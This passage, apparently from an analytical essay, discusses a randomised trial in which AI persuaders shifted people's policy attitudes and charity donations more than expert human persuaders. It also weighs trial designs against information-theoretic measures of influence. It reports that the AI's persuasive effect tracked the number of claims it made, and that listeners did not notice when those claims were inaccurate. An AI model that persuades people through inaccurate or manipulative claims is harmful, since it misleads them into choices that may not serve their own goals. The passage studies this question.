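A randomised trial provides the missing comparison with people who had no adviser. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such trials with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and then rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic.

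AI persuaders moved attitudes by about 13 points relative to the control, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

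Each persuader argued for an assigned position, much as the constant adviser always recommends door 1. The persuader's position never varied for a given proposal, so it shared 0 bits with the participants' attitudes. The trial still detects the influence because participants were randomly assigned to meet the persuader or not. It also measures the change in attitude directly, whereas the transfer entropy that Goodall and colleagues calculated for persuasion dialogues measures only how much one speaker's words help predict the other's.

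Results in points or pence are also easier to interpret than results in bits. Suppose a coin flip determines who talks to a persuader, and the conversation raises the share of people who say yes from 43.5 to 56.5 percent. The mutual information between the coin flip and the answer is then only 0.012 bits, although a 13-point change would decide most elections. If the conversation instead lowered the share from 56.5 to 43.5 percent, the mutual information would be the same, because it doesn't show the direction of an effect.

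Trials can also miss influence, because they measure average effects. With the random adviser, people use each door in 25 percent of rounds, as they do without an adviser. A trial that compared only these shares would find no effect, although the adviser changed the choice in three rounds out of four. Asking people beforehand which room they want would reveal these changes.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had the persuaders' claims checked for accuracy. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. This makes it less likely that listeners will ignore bad information, at least in a single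 conversation.

Some of the evidence about claims comes from an experiment that limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. But length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. An inaccurate claim also doesn't prove deception, because the persuader may have made a mistake.

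The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading doesn't show that the persuasion was manipulative, since people forget good arguments too.

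The trials also didn't establish whether the new choices served people's own goals. Hackenburg and colleagues could test this by showing donors which claims were inaccurate, explaining how the AI had been told to persuade them, and offering refunds. Donors keeping to their decision would be some evidence that the AI had informed them, while donors taking the refund would be a better reason to suspect manipulation than a high value on any information-theoretic measure.
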